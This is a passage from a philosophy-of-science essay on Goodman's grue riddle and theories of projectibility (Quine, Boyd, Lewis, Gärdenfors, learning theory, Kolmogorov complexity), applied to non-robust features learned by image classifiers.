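In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine argued that learning depends on an inborn sense of similarity. The Wikipedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that gets a reward for responding to a red circle and then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If every new stimulus seemed equally similar to the red circle, the animal could not form a habit. Quine called this sense of similarity an innate "spacing of qualities", and it is a clear case of inductive bias.

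On this account, people project "green" because it groups similar things. A green emerald and a blue one look less alike than two green ones do, even if both count as grue. This explains why people generalise as they do, but not why their generalisations tend to be right. Quine's answer was natural selection. He called our sense of how alike things are a "spacing of qualities". If this spacing is inherited, then spacings that lead to successful predictions will spread, because creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before reproducing.

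Quine described how people's innate standards of similarity change as they grow up, and how science eventually replaces them with standards based on its theories (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Biologists, for example, group whales with other mammals even though whales look like fish. Quine expected the general notion of similarity to disappear from a sufficiently mature science. A chemist can compare two substances by the atoms in their molecules and how these are arranged, without asking whether the substances are similar overall.

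Colour is Quine's best example of a feature that people notice but that matters little in physics. He wrote that "Color is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles." *Simple Colours* (2009) reports that most philosophers would agree with at least the second half of this remark. Colour helps people find ripe fruit, but physics has no law about red things. So although Quine explained ordinary induction by what people find salient, he did not think salience was the final test of a good predicate. In notes that Hubálek (2025) quotes, he treats relative similarity as objective but does not treat natural kinds that way. Realists take natural kinds to be groupings that exist whether or not anyone has named them.

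### What natural selection can vouch for

Dorst recounts Goodman's reply to the evolutionary argument. Until 2030, creatures that project green and creatures that project grue will make the same predictions about everything they examine. They will eat the same berries and leave the same number of offspring, so natural selection cannot yet have favoured one over the other.

That is true of the predictions, but natural selection acts on bodies. An eye can respond to wavelength without tracking the date. A creature that responded to the same light differently after 2030 would need some mechanism for keeping track of time. Building one would take energy and bring no benefit so far, so evolution would be unlikely to produce it. This reply assumes that eyes and light will go on obeying the same physical laws after 2030, and a sceptic could invent a grue-like version of those laws too.

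The evolutionary argument is itself an induction, since it relies on biology and physics, which people learned by generalising from observations. Quine knew this but did not consider it a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he denied that philosophers have any standpoint outside science from which to judge it. On his view, a scientist may therefore use the theory of evolution to explain why induction works. This is a fair answer for someone trying to understand induction from within science, but it won't persuade anybody who doubts induction altogether.

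A more practical limitation is that natural selection gives us reason to trust perception only in conditions like those in which it evolved. Human ancestors needed to recognise animals and fruit at ordinary distances in daylight. They never had to sort image files, and never gained or lost anything by noticing a change of 0.007 in pixel values.

Even within those conditions, the argument gives some reason to trust the similarities people notice, but almost none to distrust those they miss. A reliable cue can go unnoticed because a better one was available, or because an eye that could detect it would have taken more of the body's resources. For example, many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't. Our inability to see those markings doesn't make them less projectible, and Quine's argument also supports bees' reliance on them.

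### Features that nobody has used

Non-robust features seem to fail both tests, because people have not used them to make predictions and mostly can't see them. But Goodman's rules don't exclude a predicate merely for lacking a history, and they apply only when the evidence leaves a conflict unresolved.

They also concern hypotheses without exceptions, and hardly any feature of a photograph supports one. For example, some furry things are not dogs. To apply the theory to networks, we have to loosen it to something like "when two features have equally good records, prefer the better entrenched one."

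So entrenchment matters little for ordinary photographs, where robust and non-robust features already have different records. It matters more for pictures where the features have no record yet, such as the yellow-cornered ones. Furriness overrides its twin there because people have long used furriness without checking the corner first. But a faint texture and its twin are both new, so neither overrides the other. On Goodman's theory, we may rely on furriness in the new pictures but have no basis for relying on the texture, unless it inherits entrenchment from a family of textures that people already use.

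The texture's lack of entrenchment reflects people's habits, but it is also partly a reason to distrust the texture, because long use is often a sign of wide testing. People have judged animals by their fur in many places and kinds of light, and they know some of the cases where it misleads, such as toys and coats. They know much less about when a faint texture fails. However, the range of conditions is what matters here, and Goodman's measure counts how often people have used a predicate. Someone could test the texture under equally varied conditions before its use became a habit. If it passed, its lack of entrenchment would no longer be a good reason to distrust it.

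Salience matters more directly when a network is predicting a human judgment. If "dog" means whatever people would call a dog when they look at the picture, the features they see help determine the correct answer. A texture they can't see may correlate with that answer in a given set of pictures, but changing it won't change what they say. This is why the altered panda still counts as a panda. But suppose a network predicts from a scan whether a patient will fall ill within five years. The illness doesn't depend on what a doctor notices in the scan, so doctors' inability to see a pattern is a much weaker reason to reject it.

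A network trained on human labels inherits only part of the entrenchment of human predicates. If it relies on a texture to recognize dogs, it in effect uses the hypothesis "pictures with this texture are mostly dogs". The labels supply the predicate "dog", which is as well entrenched as any. But the network has to find the texture itself, and any useful feature will do, whether or not people use it.

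The labels don't fully fix the meaning of "dog" either. Training on labelled pictures is much like teaching a child by pointing, and it has the weakness Dorst describes, because the examples fit many classes. A child usually learns the intended one because, if Quine is right, the child and the parent were born with similar ways of grouping what they see. A network starts without them, though its designers build in some human assumptions, for example by making it treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. These assumptions leave out most of what people share.

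Dorst's problem is easier to deal with for a network, though. An engineer can test whether the network has learned a texture or the texture's twin by giving it pictures with yellow corners and seeing what it does. The test shows which feature the network uses on those pictures, but not which one it should use.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, hoped to avoid such questions. His *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) suggests that AI must solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that Quine's is probably one to evade. In a sense engineers have evaded it, since they can build a good classifier without a theory of similarity. But if Quine is right that no learner can generalise without some prior spacing of qualities, engineers still choose a spacing whenever they choose a design and a training method.

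Engineers also select among these spacings, because they keep designs that score well and abandon those that don't. This supports a network's way of grouping pictures in the same way that Quine claimed natural selection supports ours, and with the same limits. Natural selection tested human vision on problems of survival, while engineers test networks mainly on collections of photographs. As long as every corner in those photographs is red, a design that favours the switching rule doesn't score any worse for it.

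## Projectible features are those that follow natural kinds

Many philosophers think "green" is fit for prediction because of facts about the emeralds, not because of how people use the word or perceive the colour. They think this explanation would hold even if nobody had ever used the word or seen the colour. On this view, projectible predicates pick out natural kinds, which are groupings that belong to the structure of the world. Gold and tigers are standard examples of natural kinds, while things discovered on a Tuesday are a standard example of a grouping that is not one.

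Natural kinds would explain why scientists sometimes generalise from very few cases. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, points out that Robert Millikan drew a conclusion about the charge of all electrons from measurements on a fairly small number of oil drops. Erwin Chargaff based his rules about the composition of DNA on nine types of organism. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that small samples are reliable when the population is uniform in the relevant respect, as the members of a kind are.

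If this is right, the fact that people can't see a feature has no direct bearing on whether it is projectible. Two imaginary examples help show what the different versions of the view imply. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of dogs and frogs relies on both a faint texture, which comes from the way hairs lie side by side and catch the light, and a faint grid, which comes from image compression. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards some detail in each, which can leave traces at the edges of the blocks. If most of the dog pictures came from a website that compresses them heavily, and most of the frog pictures from one that doesn't, the grid will correlate with the label "dog". Assume also that small changes to a picture can reverse either pattern, so both are non-robust features.

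### Mechanisms that keep properties together

According to an old theory, every natural kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else does. Gold fits this theory because every gold atom has 79 protons, but biologists know of no gene or bodily trait that could define a species in this way. In the 1990s the American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser theory: a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. He called these *homeostatic property clusters*, after the processes by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.

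Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, lists interbreeding, shared descent, embryonic development and environmental pressures among the mechanisms behind a species. One property predicts another because they have common causes. An animal without stripes can still be a tiger, but a zoologist who sees a tiger's stripes can expect it to hunt, because the same inheritance tends to produce both.

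Mechanisms also give us a reason to prefer green to grue. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some colours of light more than others. This process doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined the stone, so we have a reason to expect green emeralds rather than blue ones in 2031. A sceptic could also invent grue-like versions of "chromium" and "absorb", but that leads towards translating the whole of science, and Norton argued that a complete translation might only restate the same facts in another notation.

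The fur texture counts as projectible on Boyd's account. The processes that make an animal a dog also give it fur, and the fur produces the texture, so the texture belongs with the other signs of a dog even if nobody has noticed it. Its twin, which reverses when the corner pixel is yellow, is not projectible, because the way hair reflects light has nothing to do with the corner of the picture. We can also tell from the mechanism that the texture will mislead in pictures of hairless dogs, which lack it, and of fur coats, which have it. An adversary can also add the texture to a picture of a frog, which has no fur. We can therefore project the texture to new photographs but not to doctored ones, so a feature can follow a kind and still be non-robust.

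The compression grid also passes the test, because a single program produces the grid, the missing detail and the small file size together. "Heavily compressed picture" is therefore a good cluster. The link between the grid and dogs has a cause too, which is the practices of the two websites. But the grid follows a kind of picture rather than the kind of animal the label names, and the link between them will last only as long as the websites keep to those practices.

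This counts against the grid only because the network's task is to recognise dogs. An investigator who wanted to know where a picture came from would rely on the grid and ignore the fur. So human purposes enter Boyd's account when someone decides which cluster matters. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, note that Boyd came to treat naturalness as relative to a scientific discipline, and accepted that there are several legitimate ways to divide up the world. But once someone has chosen to ask about dogs, whether a texture comes from fur or from a website's software is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on that choice or on what people can see.

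Boyd's requirement of a mechanism may be too strict. No mechanism seems to keep an electron's charge and mass together, yet electrons are as good a natural kind as any. The philosopher Matthew Slater therefore requires only that a cluster of properties be stable. He compares the properties to three friends who like going to the mall together, so that spotting one is a good sign that the others are there. Manolo Martínez changed the example to a tense love triangle, in which seeing one person reveals nothing about the others, but seeing two together is a good sign that the third is absent. He thinks some groups of interacting genes behave like this, so that the combination carries information missing from the individual genes. A network's features could be similar, since each can combine many pixels that reveal almost nothing individually.

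### Naturalness as a basic fact

The American philosopher David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Grue is then as much a property as green, and any two things share infinitely many properties, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike. These properties "carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". To account for resemblance, we need to single out a small minority of *natural* properties. Sharing a natural property makes things alike in some way, which sharing grue does not, and natural properties give things their causal powers.

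Lewis considers several accounts of what makes a property natural. One is that its instances all contain the same universal, an entity wholly present in each of them. Another is that resemblance between things is a basic fact, which can be used to define the natural properties. A third is that it is a primitive fact, not analyzed further, that some classes are natural and others are not. On any of these accounts, naturalness doesn't depend on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, those who use the notion generally hold that green would still have been more natural than grue if intelligent life had never existed.

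Lewis later proposed a way to compare how natural properties are. Some are perfectly natural, and he expected physics to identify them. Any other property is more natural the shorter and simpler its definition in terms of those. For instance, if adjacency and electric charge are perfectly natural, then being next to something charged is more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged. This answers Goodman, who had shown that comparing the lengths of definitions is useless until somebody decides which words are basic. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are basic, whatever words we choose. But his measure may not settle the case of the emeralds. The philosopher Theodore Sider worried that green, like many everyday properties, has only an infinitely long definition in terms of fundamental physics. The same would be true of grue, so the two would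 be equally natural.

This measure doesn't favour the features people notice in pictures. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels is easy to define in terms of the light recorded at each point, while a definition of "furry" has to mention hair and skin. The compression grid may therefore be more natural than furriness, though a feature with thousands of unrelated weights would be much less natural than either. But the grid is a poor way to identify dogs in pictures from a third website, so naturalness in this sense isn't enough to make a feature projectible for a given label.

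It is also hard to know which properties are natural. If naturalness is primitive, we can say that some fact favours green over grue, but we cannot check this independently. Some philosophers suspect that no such fact exists, and that people who call green more natural are mistaking their own interests for the structure of the world.

### Green as a region in a space

A practical test comes from cognitive science. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, represents concepts in spaces whose dimensions are qualities, often drawn from how perception works. The dimensions of colour space, for instance, are hue, saturation and brightness, with the hues arranged in a circle. The closer two things are in a space, the more similar they are. A property corresponds to a region, and a region is *convex* if every point between any two of its points also lies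 inside it. A disc is convex, for example, but a ring isn't. Gärdenfors had proposed in 1990 that a property is natural only if its region is convex.

To see how this separates green from grue, we can space six colours equally around the circle, so that green covers the hues from 150° to 210° and blue those from 210° to 270°. We then add a dimension for the date when somebody first examines a thing. Green forms a straight band along this dimension, while grue follows the green band until 2030 and then jumps to the blue one. A green thing with a hue of 200°, first examined in 2027, and a blue thing with a hue of 260°, first examined in 2031, are both grue. The point halfway between them has a hue of 230° and a date of 2029. A thing at that point is blue and was first examined before 2030, so it isn't grue. The region for grue is therefore not convex.

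Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, objects that this result depends on the choice of space. Gärdenfors himself had remarked that it isn't difficult to construct a space in which grue is convex. In our example, we can leave the circle alone before 2030 and flip it afterwards, moving each hue h to 420° − h. Green and blue then change places, and grue becomes the straight band.

| Two things with the same property | Halfway between them in the ordinary space | Halfway between them in the flipped space |
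|---|---|---|
| Grue: 200° in 2027 and 260° in 2031 | 230° in 2029, which is blue and so not grue | 180° in 2029, which is green and so grue |
| Green: 200° in 2027 and 160° in 2031 | 180° in 2029, which is green | Position 230° in 2029, which is blue |

Before 2030 the two spaces are identical, so they fit every judgment of similarity made so far equally well. Gärdenfors answered that a legitimate space has natural dimensions, and that Goodman's predicates don't provide any. Täljedal replies that the naturalness of the dimensions, not convexity, is then excluding grue. Convexity also seems to exclude predicates we want to keep. A mortal creature is first alive and then dead, so the region for "mortal" jumps at some date much as grue does, but the prediction that the people now alive will die is among the safest we can make.

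Human salience also enters through the choice of space. Scholz (2024) explains in *Conceptual Spaces* that researchers often build these spaces by asking people how similar things are and then arranging the things so that the distances match the answers. If people see no difference between the panda and its altered copy, both pictures occupy the same point, and no region can contain one without the other. By the same reasoning, neither the fur texture nor the compression grid is a property in that space. The test would exclude them however well they predicted, because people can't see them.

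One could instead use the network's own space, with the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the dimensions, but this makes the test far too easy. With two labels, the network outputs "dog" whenever a weighted sum of those outputs, plus a constant, is above zero. If two points both have totals above zero, so does any point between them, because its total lies between theirs. The region for "dog" is therefore convex whatever the network has learned, and even a network that had learned to swap the labels when the corner pixel turned yellow would pass.

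Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that Gärdenfors has solved only half of the problem. Convexity reduces the endless supply of predicates to a manageable number, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones match the world. Orcs and wizards, they suggest, would probably count as natural kinds. They propose using measurement to solve the other half, because scientists design and calibrate instruments to reduce the influence of the person using them. For example, a rod carried crosswise won't fit through an opening narrower than its length, whatever anyone thinks about it. A space based on measurements of light would include both of our faint textures, but it wouldn't tell us which to trust as a sign of a dog, since an instrument can measure the grid as accurately as the fur.

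### Naturalness as projectibility

Boyd and Lewis both hoped to use naturalness to explain successful prediction. In *Kinds, Projectibility and Explanation* (2005), Häggqvist rejected appeals to both hidden microstructure and causal mechanisms. He proposed "bare projectibilism", the view that a kind needs only to be projectible to count as natural. The kind may have an essence or a mechanism, but its properties may also occur together as a brute fact.

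Valero develops the view by making naturalness a matter of degree. A kind can be projectible because its generalisations are robust, meaning that they have few exceptions and hold in a wide range of circumstances, or because they are varied, meaning that there are many different ones. (Ilyas and colleagues use "robust" in a different sense, which concerns small changes to a picture.) Electrons support few generalisations, but those have no exceptions. At the other extreme, even "things heavier than my head" supports some useless predictions, so nearly every grouping is at least slightly natural.

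Degrees of naturalness allow finer comparisons than a single line between natural and unnatural kinds. People once used "fish" for aquatic animals in general, including whales and starfish, and now use it for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The older category let people predict that an animal would need water to survive, but the newer one supports more interesting generalisations, and both are more useful for prediction than "wet creature".

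Valero also insists that projectibility doesn't depend on anyone making the predictions. A critic, Quayshawn Spencer, argued that the element tennessine is a natural kind but not a projectible one, because chemists had made only six atoms of it and each had lasted less than a second. Valero answers that this limits what chemists can learn about tennessine but not what is true of it, and that models already predict a melting point between 350 and 550 °C. A pattern that only a network can detect could likewise be projectible even if no person could use it.

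The fur texture would probably do well on both criteria. It should appear in sharp pictures from many cameras, and it indicates other things about the animal, such as that it is a mammal. The grid would do well as a sign of compression but badly as a sign of a dog. These judgments don't refer to what people find salient, although somebody still has to decide which predictions to count.

Bare projectibilism, however, doesn't answer Goodman's question of why green is projectible and grue is not. If being natural simply means being projectible, saying that green is more natural only repeats that it is more projectible. We can't find out which is more projectible by counting exceptions either, because before 2030 "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as many as "all emeralds are green". Whether grue is less projectible than green depends on what later emeralds are like, which is what we wanted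 to predict. This isn't a flaw in Valero's paper, which is about what makes a kind natural and doesn't try to solve the riddle.

### Relying on science to find the kinds

Boyd's account partly avoids this circle, because a biologist can study how hair reflects light without counting any labelled photographs. But biologists rely on induction too, and so already need to know which predicates are projectible. In reply to this objection, Hatef agrees that we can't use scientific method to justify its own predicates, but argues that we have reason to believe scientists have found real kinds because of philosophical arguments for scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is. According to the best known of these arguments, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Scholz relies on the same argument, citing rockets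 to Mars and the polio vaccine.

Hatef admits that the argument helps only if we can justify inferring the best explanation without relying on induction. That seems doubtful, since part of our reason for trusting good explanations is that similar ones have held up before. So the appeal to science probably can't convince someone who has no view yet about which predicates to project. It can still help someone who accepts most of science and wants to know about one new feature, as researchers studying a network usually do.

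His defence works better against the charge that scientific kinds merely reflect human interests. Scientists invent theoretical concepts for their own purposes, but quarks don't depend on people the way money does, since nothing would be money if nobody treated it as money. Scientists have also moved away from grouping things by apparent similarity. Early classifications of the elements gave colour a significant role, while the periodic table uses atomic number, which nobody can see. In a study of people judging fish, beginners went by body shape, while experts also considered ecology. Intuitive similarity is also inconsistent. People readily say that an ellipse is like a circle but not that a circle is like an ellipse, although resemblance should hold equally in both directions.

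By this standard, a texture can be projectible even if it is too faint for people to see. But chemists had more than a correlation to support classifying elements by atomic number, because an element's reactivity depends on it. For a texture that a network has found, the correlation with a label may be the only evidence. If researchers trace the texture to the animal's fur, they have a reason to rely on it in pictures from a new website, and if they trace it to image compression, they have a reason not to. Until they find the source, a realist can hold that there is a fact about whether the texture follows the animal, but can't say what it is.

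## Projectible features are those that statistics or simplicity selects

Some philosophers and computer scientists hope to sort projectible predicates from unprojectible ones by formal criteria, such as the sampling method, the number of rules the learner could choose from, and the length of each rule's shortest statement. Applying these criteria doesn't require finding the source of a pattern or asking whether anyone has noticed it, so a feature that nobody can see might meet them as easily as a visible one.

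### Random samples and arbitrary sets

For any property, the share of things that have it is roughly the same in most samples of a reasonable size as in the large collection they come from. This is why a pollster can learn about a city from a few hundred of its residents. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, base an answer to Goodman on this fact about sets. They simulated drawing 100 things at random from 10,000. When half of the collection had the property, the share in the sample differed from the true share by just under 4 percentage points on average. The difference was smaller for rarer or more common properties.

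On this account, a property doesn't need to be natural to be projectible. In the simulation, a computer chose at random which things had the property, so those things had nothing else in common. Thorn and Schurz point out that the sample would be just as reliable even if someone assigned the property to things as unlike one another as possible.

Grue also fails because the set of grue things depends on which things we happen to sample. Thorn and Schurz show this with a variant, grue\*, which applies to green things in the sample and to things outside it that aren't green. Suppose we sample 100 emeralds from a collection of 10,000, all of them green. The 100 in the sample are grue\* and the other 9,900 are not, so grue\* emeralds make up 100% of the sample but only 1% of the collection. If we had drawn a different 100, those would have been the grue\* ones.

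Random sampling is therefore not enough. Thorn and Schurz also require "domain stability", which means roughly that drawing a different sample would not have changed what the things themselves are like. They admit that one could instead write the simulation to fix which things are grue\* and let their colours depend on the sample, which would make grue\* projectible instead of green. They exclude this for real emeralds because green is an *intrinsic* property, one that depends only on the thing and its parts. A speaker of the grue language might insist that grue is the intrinsic one. Thorn and Schurz answer that this is a disagreement about fact, and that common sense and science favour green. Their answer is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of physical fact that Norton thought could break the symmetry, so statistics alone don't break it.

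Real samples of emeralds also aren't quite random. An emerald that stays in the ground until 2031 has no chance of being in a sample drawn today. We can treat today's emeralds as a fair sample of all emeralds only if we already believe that an emerald's date of discovery is unrelated to its colour.

The account does better with pictures from a single collection. A fixed feature's value depends only on the picture, not on whether the picture is in the test set. A random test set therefore shows how well the feature predicts labels in the rest of the collection, whether the feature is furriness, a faint texture, a compression grid or the twin of any of these.

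It is harder to justify projecting a rule that the learner chose after seeing the data. Thorn and Schurz discuss a device, invented by the philosopher Eric Johannesson, that takes a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. We try 1,000 numbers at random, and every result fits some function f. Another function, f\*, agrees with f on those 1,000 numbers and disagrees with it on all the others. We can define f\* without mentioning the sample by listing the 1,000 numbers. Thorn and Schurz conclude that neither function is projectible unless we already had a reason to expect one more than the other. Nearly all photographs are unique too, so a rule that a network has built to fit its training photographs is in the same position until someone tests it on new ones.

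Natural categories still have a small advantage. In another simulation, Thorn and Schurz placed a million imaginary objects in clusters around eight prototypes in a four-dimensional space. They divided the space into eight categories, either by cutting it into equal slices along one dimension or by grouping the sampled objects by similarity. The categories based on similarity gave slightly smaller errors when the sample was small, but the advantage faded as the sample grew. It might matter to an animal that has to learn from a few encounters, but it matters much less to a network trained on 50,000 pictures.

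### Counting the hypotheses

In learning theory, a learner can choose its rule after seeing the data, as long as it chooses from a limited set fixed beforehand. Suppose this set, H, is finite, and the learner picks a rule that fits all m training examples. We want to know how often this rule might be wrong about new examples from the same source.

1. Take a bad rule, one that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of all cases. It fits a single random example with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
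2. If H contains |H| rules, the probability that at least one bad rule fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Call this probability δ and solve for ε. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, any rule in H that fits all the examples satisfies

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose there are 1,000 rules, and we want an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Then (ln 1,000 + ln 100) / 0.05 = (6.908 + 4.605) / 0.05 ≈ 230.3, so 231 examples are enough. With a million rules we would need only 369, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

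The wording of the rules makes no difference to this calculation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl making this point in 1978. Pearl had derived guarantees for sets of simply worded hypotheses, but noted that any other set of the same size would have given identical results. The guarantee is therefore the same for a thousand grue-like rules as for a thousand ordinary ones.

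The theorem's guarantee depends on how few rules are in H, not on how simple each rule is. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues offered a similar theorem as support for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. There are few short descriptions, so a learner restricted to them has a small H. But a small H can also consist of rules with very long descriptions, and Sterkenburg cites a parallel "Anti-Occam" result by Daniel Herrmann that gives a learner restricted in that way the same guarantee.

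For an infinite set of rules, theorists replace the count with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that are simple to state can still have a high VC dimension. For example, the rules based on the curve sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable α can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. Sterkenburg explains that VC dimension depends only on which labels the rules assign to which cases, not on how the rules are described. A change of language therefore cannot alter it unless the cases themselves are redescribed.

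However, these guarantees don't distinguish green from grue. If H contains the ordinary rule for cats and dogs and the red-corner switching rule, both get the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, note that no general guarantee exists when the test data come from a different source.

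Someone also has to choose H. A small set gives a strong guarantee, but it may contain no rule that fits the data. In that case, the more general version of the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in H, which may be a poor one. Sterkenburg therefore calls the justification "model-relative", meaning that it shows how to proceed from assumptions but doesn't supply them. But those assumptions needn't have anything to do with what people can see. An engineer can limit a network's size without knowing which features it will use.

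### Measuring simplicity in bits

We can choose between rules that fit equally well by comparing the lengths of their descriptions. Suppose we want to record the labels of 1,000 pictures, half of them dogs and half frogs. Memorising the labels means listing them all, which takes 1,000 bits at one bit each. If a rule that takes 100 bits to write down gets all but 20 labels right, we can instead record the rule and its exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify one picture in 1,000, so the exceptions take 200 bits and the whole record takes 300. This is 700 bits shorter than the full list, which suggests that the rule captures some regularity in the labels.

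The length depends on the language. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a theory that limits this dependence. They measured the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, now usually called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A programming language is universal if people can write any possible computation in it. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

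|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Here K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) is the same for B. The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program written in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x produces an A program for x. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

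A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for objects whose descriptions run to millions of bits, but it can matter in Goodman's riddle, where the hypotheses are short. Suppose that "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in language A and "all emeralds are grue" takes 40, while in language B the lengths are reversed. The theorem allows this if c is at least 30. A common way to turn lengths into degrees of belief is to halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. The user of A then favours green by 2³⁰ to 1, about a billion to one, and the user of B favours grue by the same odds.

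Observing more emeralds before 2030 won't change these odds, since both hypotheses fit them equally well. The constant is fixed for any two languages but has no upper limit across all languages, so for any finite amount of data one can devise a language that favours grue strongly enough.

### Tying simplicity to measurement

Scorzato thinks this dependence on language rules out Kolmogorov complexity as a guide to belief, and proposes to remove the dependence by considering what scientists can measure. He assumes that a single direct measurement always gives a central value surrounded by a convex region of uncertainty. A thermometer can read 20 ± 1 °C, but one reading can't be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". He then defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only formulations that are logically equivalent to the original and allow the same measurements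 with the same precision.

Suppose someone examines a new emerald around midnight at the start of 2030, using a clock that may be wrong by a minute. The instrument shows that the stone is green. In ordinary terms, the result is a single region covering shades of green and two minutes of time. In the language of grue and bleen, the stone is grue if it was examined before midnight and bleen if after, so the region splits in two. On Scorzato's assumption, this means that nobody has measured grue directly. A theory about grue emeralds therefore has to define grue from colour and time, which makes the theory longer.

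Scorzato also answers the objection that somebody could build an instrument that detects grue directly. An instrument made from known parts, he argues, would have to report a wider range of possibilities around midnight, which would make the theory less precise. To keep the precision, the theory's supporters would have to postulate a new measurable quantity and new physical laws, which would make the theory longer. He concludes that people can choose which words to treat as basic but have much less freedom over what their instruments respond to.

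The proposal handles twins well when applied to networks. A camera measures the colour of a corner pixel with some error. If the colour is near the boundary between red and yellow, a measure of furriness still falls within one narrow range, but its twin may have either that value or the opposite one. A description of the twin in terms of measured light must also include everything needed to describe furriness, plus a clause about the corner. These are reasons to prefer furriness to its twin, and a faint texture to its twin, that don't depend on what people notice.

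Scorzato has another argument against grue that doesn't apply to the switching feature. A jeweller in 2040 with a tray of green emeralds can't tell which are grue unless somebody recorded when each was first examined, which usually nobody will have done. But a picture always contains its corner pixel, so anyone can work out the feature's value.

The proposal does less to separate the fur texture from the compression grid. A program can compute both from the measured light, and a pattern that repeats every eight pixels probably has the shorter description. So if both predict the labels perfectly in one collection, the proposal selects the rule about the grid. Scorzato could reply that a theory has to fit all the available evidence, including pictures from other websites, where the grid would fail. That is right, but then the other pictures rule out the grid, rather than simplicity, and the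 researcher needs to have them.

The argument about emeralds also has a gap, because no measurement made so far splits in two when translated into grue terms. To expect a split at midnight, we must assume that clocks and colour instruments will work then as they do now, which is already a prediction about 2030. Scorzato accepts this kind of limitation. He aims to identify the assumptions behind scientists' choices of theory, not to show that those choices will turn out right, and he invites critics to find a case where his criterion conflicts with scientific consensus. He adds that in practice scientists estimate complexity using their existing vocabulary, because nobody can search every possible formulation. For a texture without a name, the estimate would then depend partly on which concepts people have already found useful.

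### What counting shows about learning

One can prove by counting that a learner with no preference among rules can't learn anything. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions that return yes or no for each combination. If a learner sees the correct answers for 64 combinations, the other 64 answers could still be anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit what it has seen.

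For any combination the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of the functions that fit its data return yes, so either prediction is right for half of them. Averaged over all these functions, every learner therefore gets 50% of the unseen answers right. Any complete set of 64 predictions is entirely right for one function and entirely wrong for another.

This is a simple case of the *no-free-lunch theorems* that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. The finite-class bound doesn't help here either. If H contains all 2¹²⁸ functions and we ask for 99% confidence, the upper bound on the error is 146%, which rules out no error rate.

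The theorems seem to imply that no learning method is better justified than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Grünwald, 2022) traces this conclusion to the idea that a learning algorithm should work from data alone. Many standard algorithms also require a model, which expresses the user's assumptions, and one can justify such an algorithm by showing that it does as well as possible relative to that model.

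The average over all functions isn't neutral either. Giving every function the same weight means assuming that each answer came from a separate fair coin flip, so the answers already seen carry no information about the others and nobody can learn from them. But we can't infer from this which assumption to make instead.

### The bias of neural networks towards simple functions

Neural networks generalise, so they must favour some functions over others. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference on Boolean functions with seven inputs. They used a ten-layer network that can represent all 2¹²⁸ of them. Before training, they set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

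The functions that came up again and again were the simple ones. To measure complexity, Mingard and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 answers in a fixed order and applied a method related to file compression, which gives a low score to strings with many repeated parts. The probability of a function fell roughly by half for each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the network was about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function picked at random from the full list would almost always be complex.

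To test whether this bias explains generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which is known to make this type of network behave more chaotically. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that the initial weights now usually produced one of them. They then trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 cases, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64.

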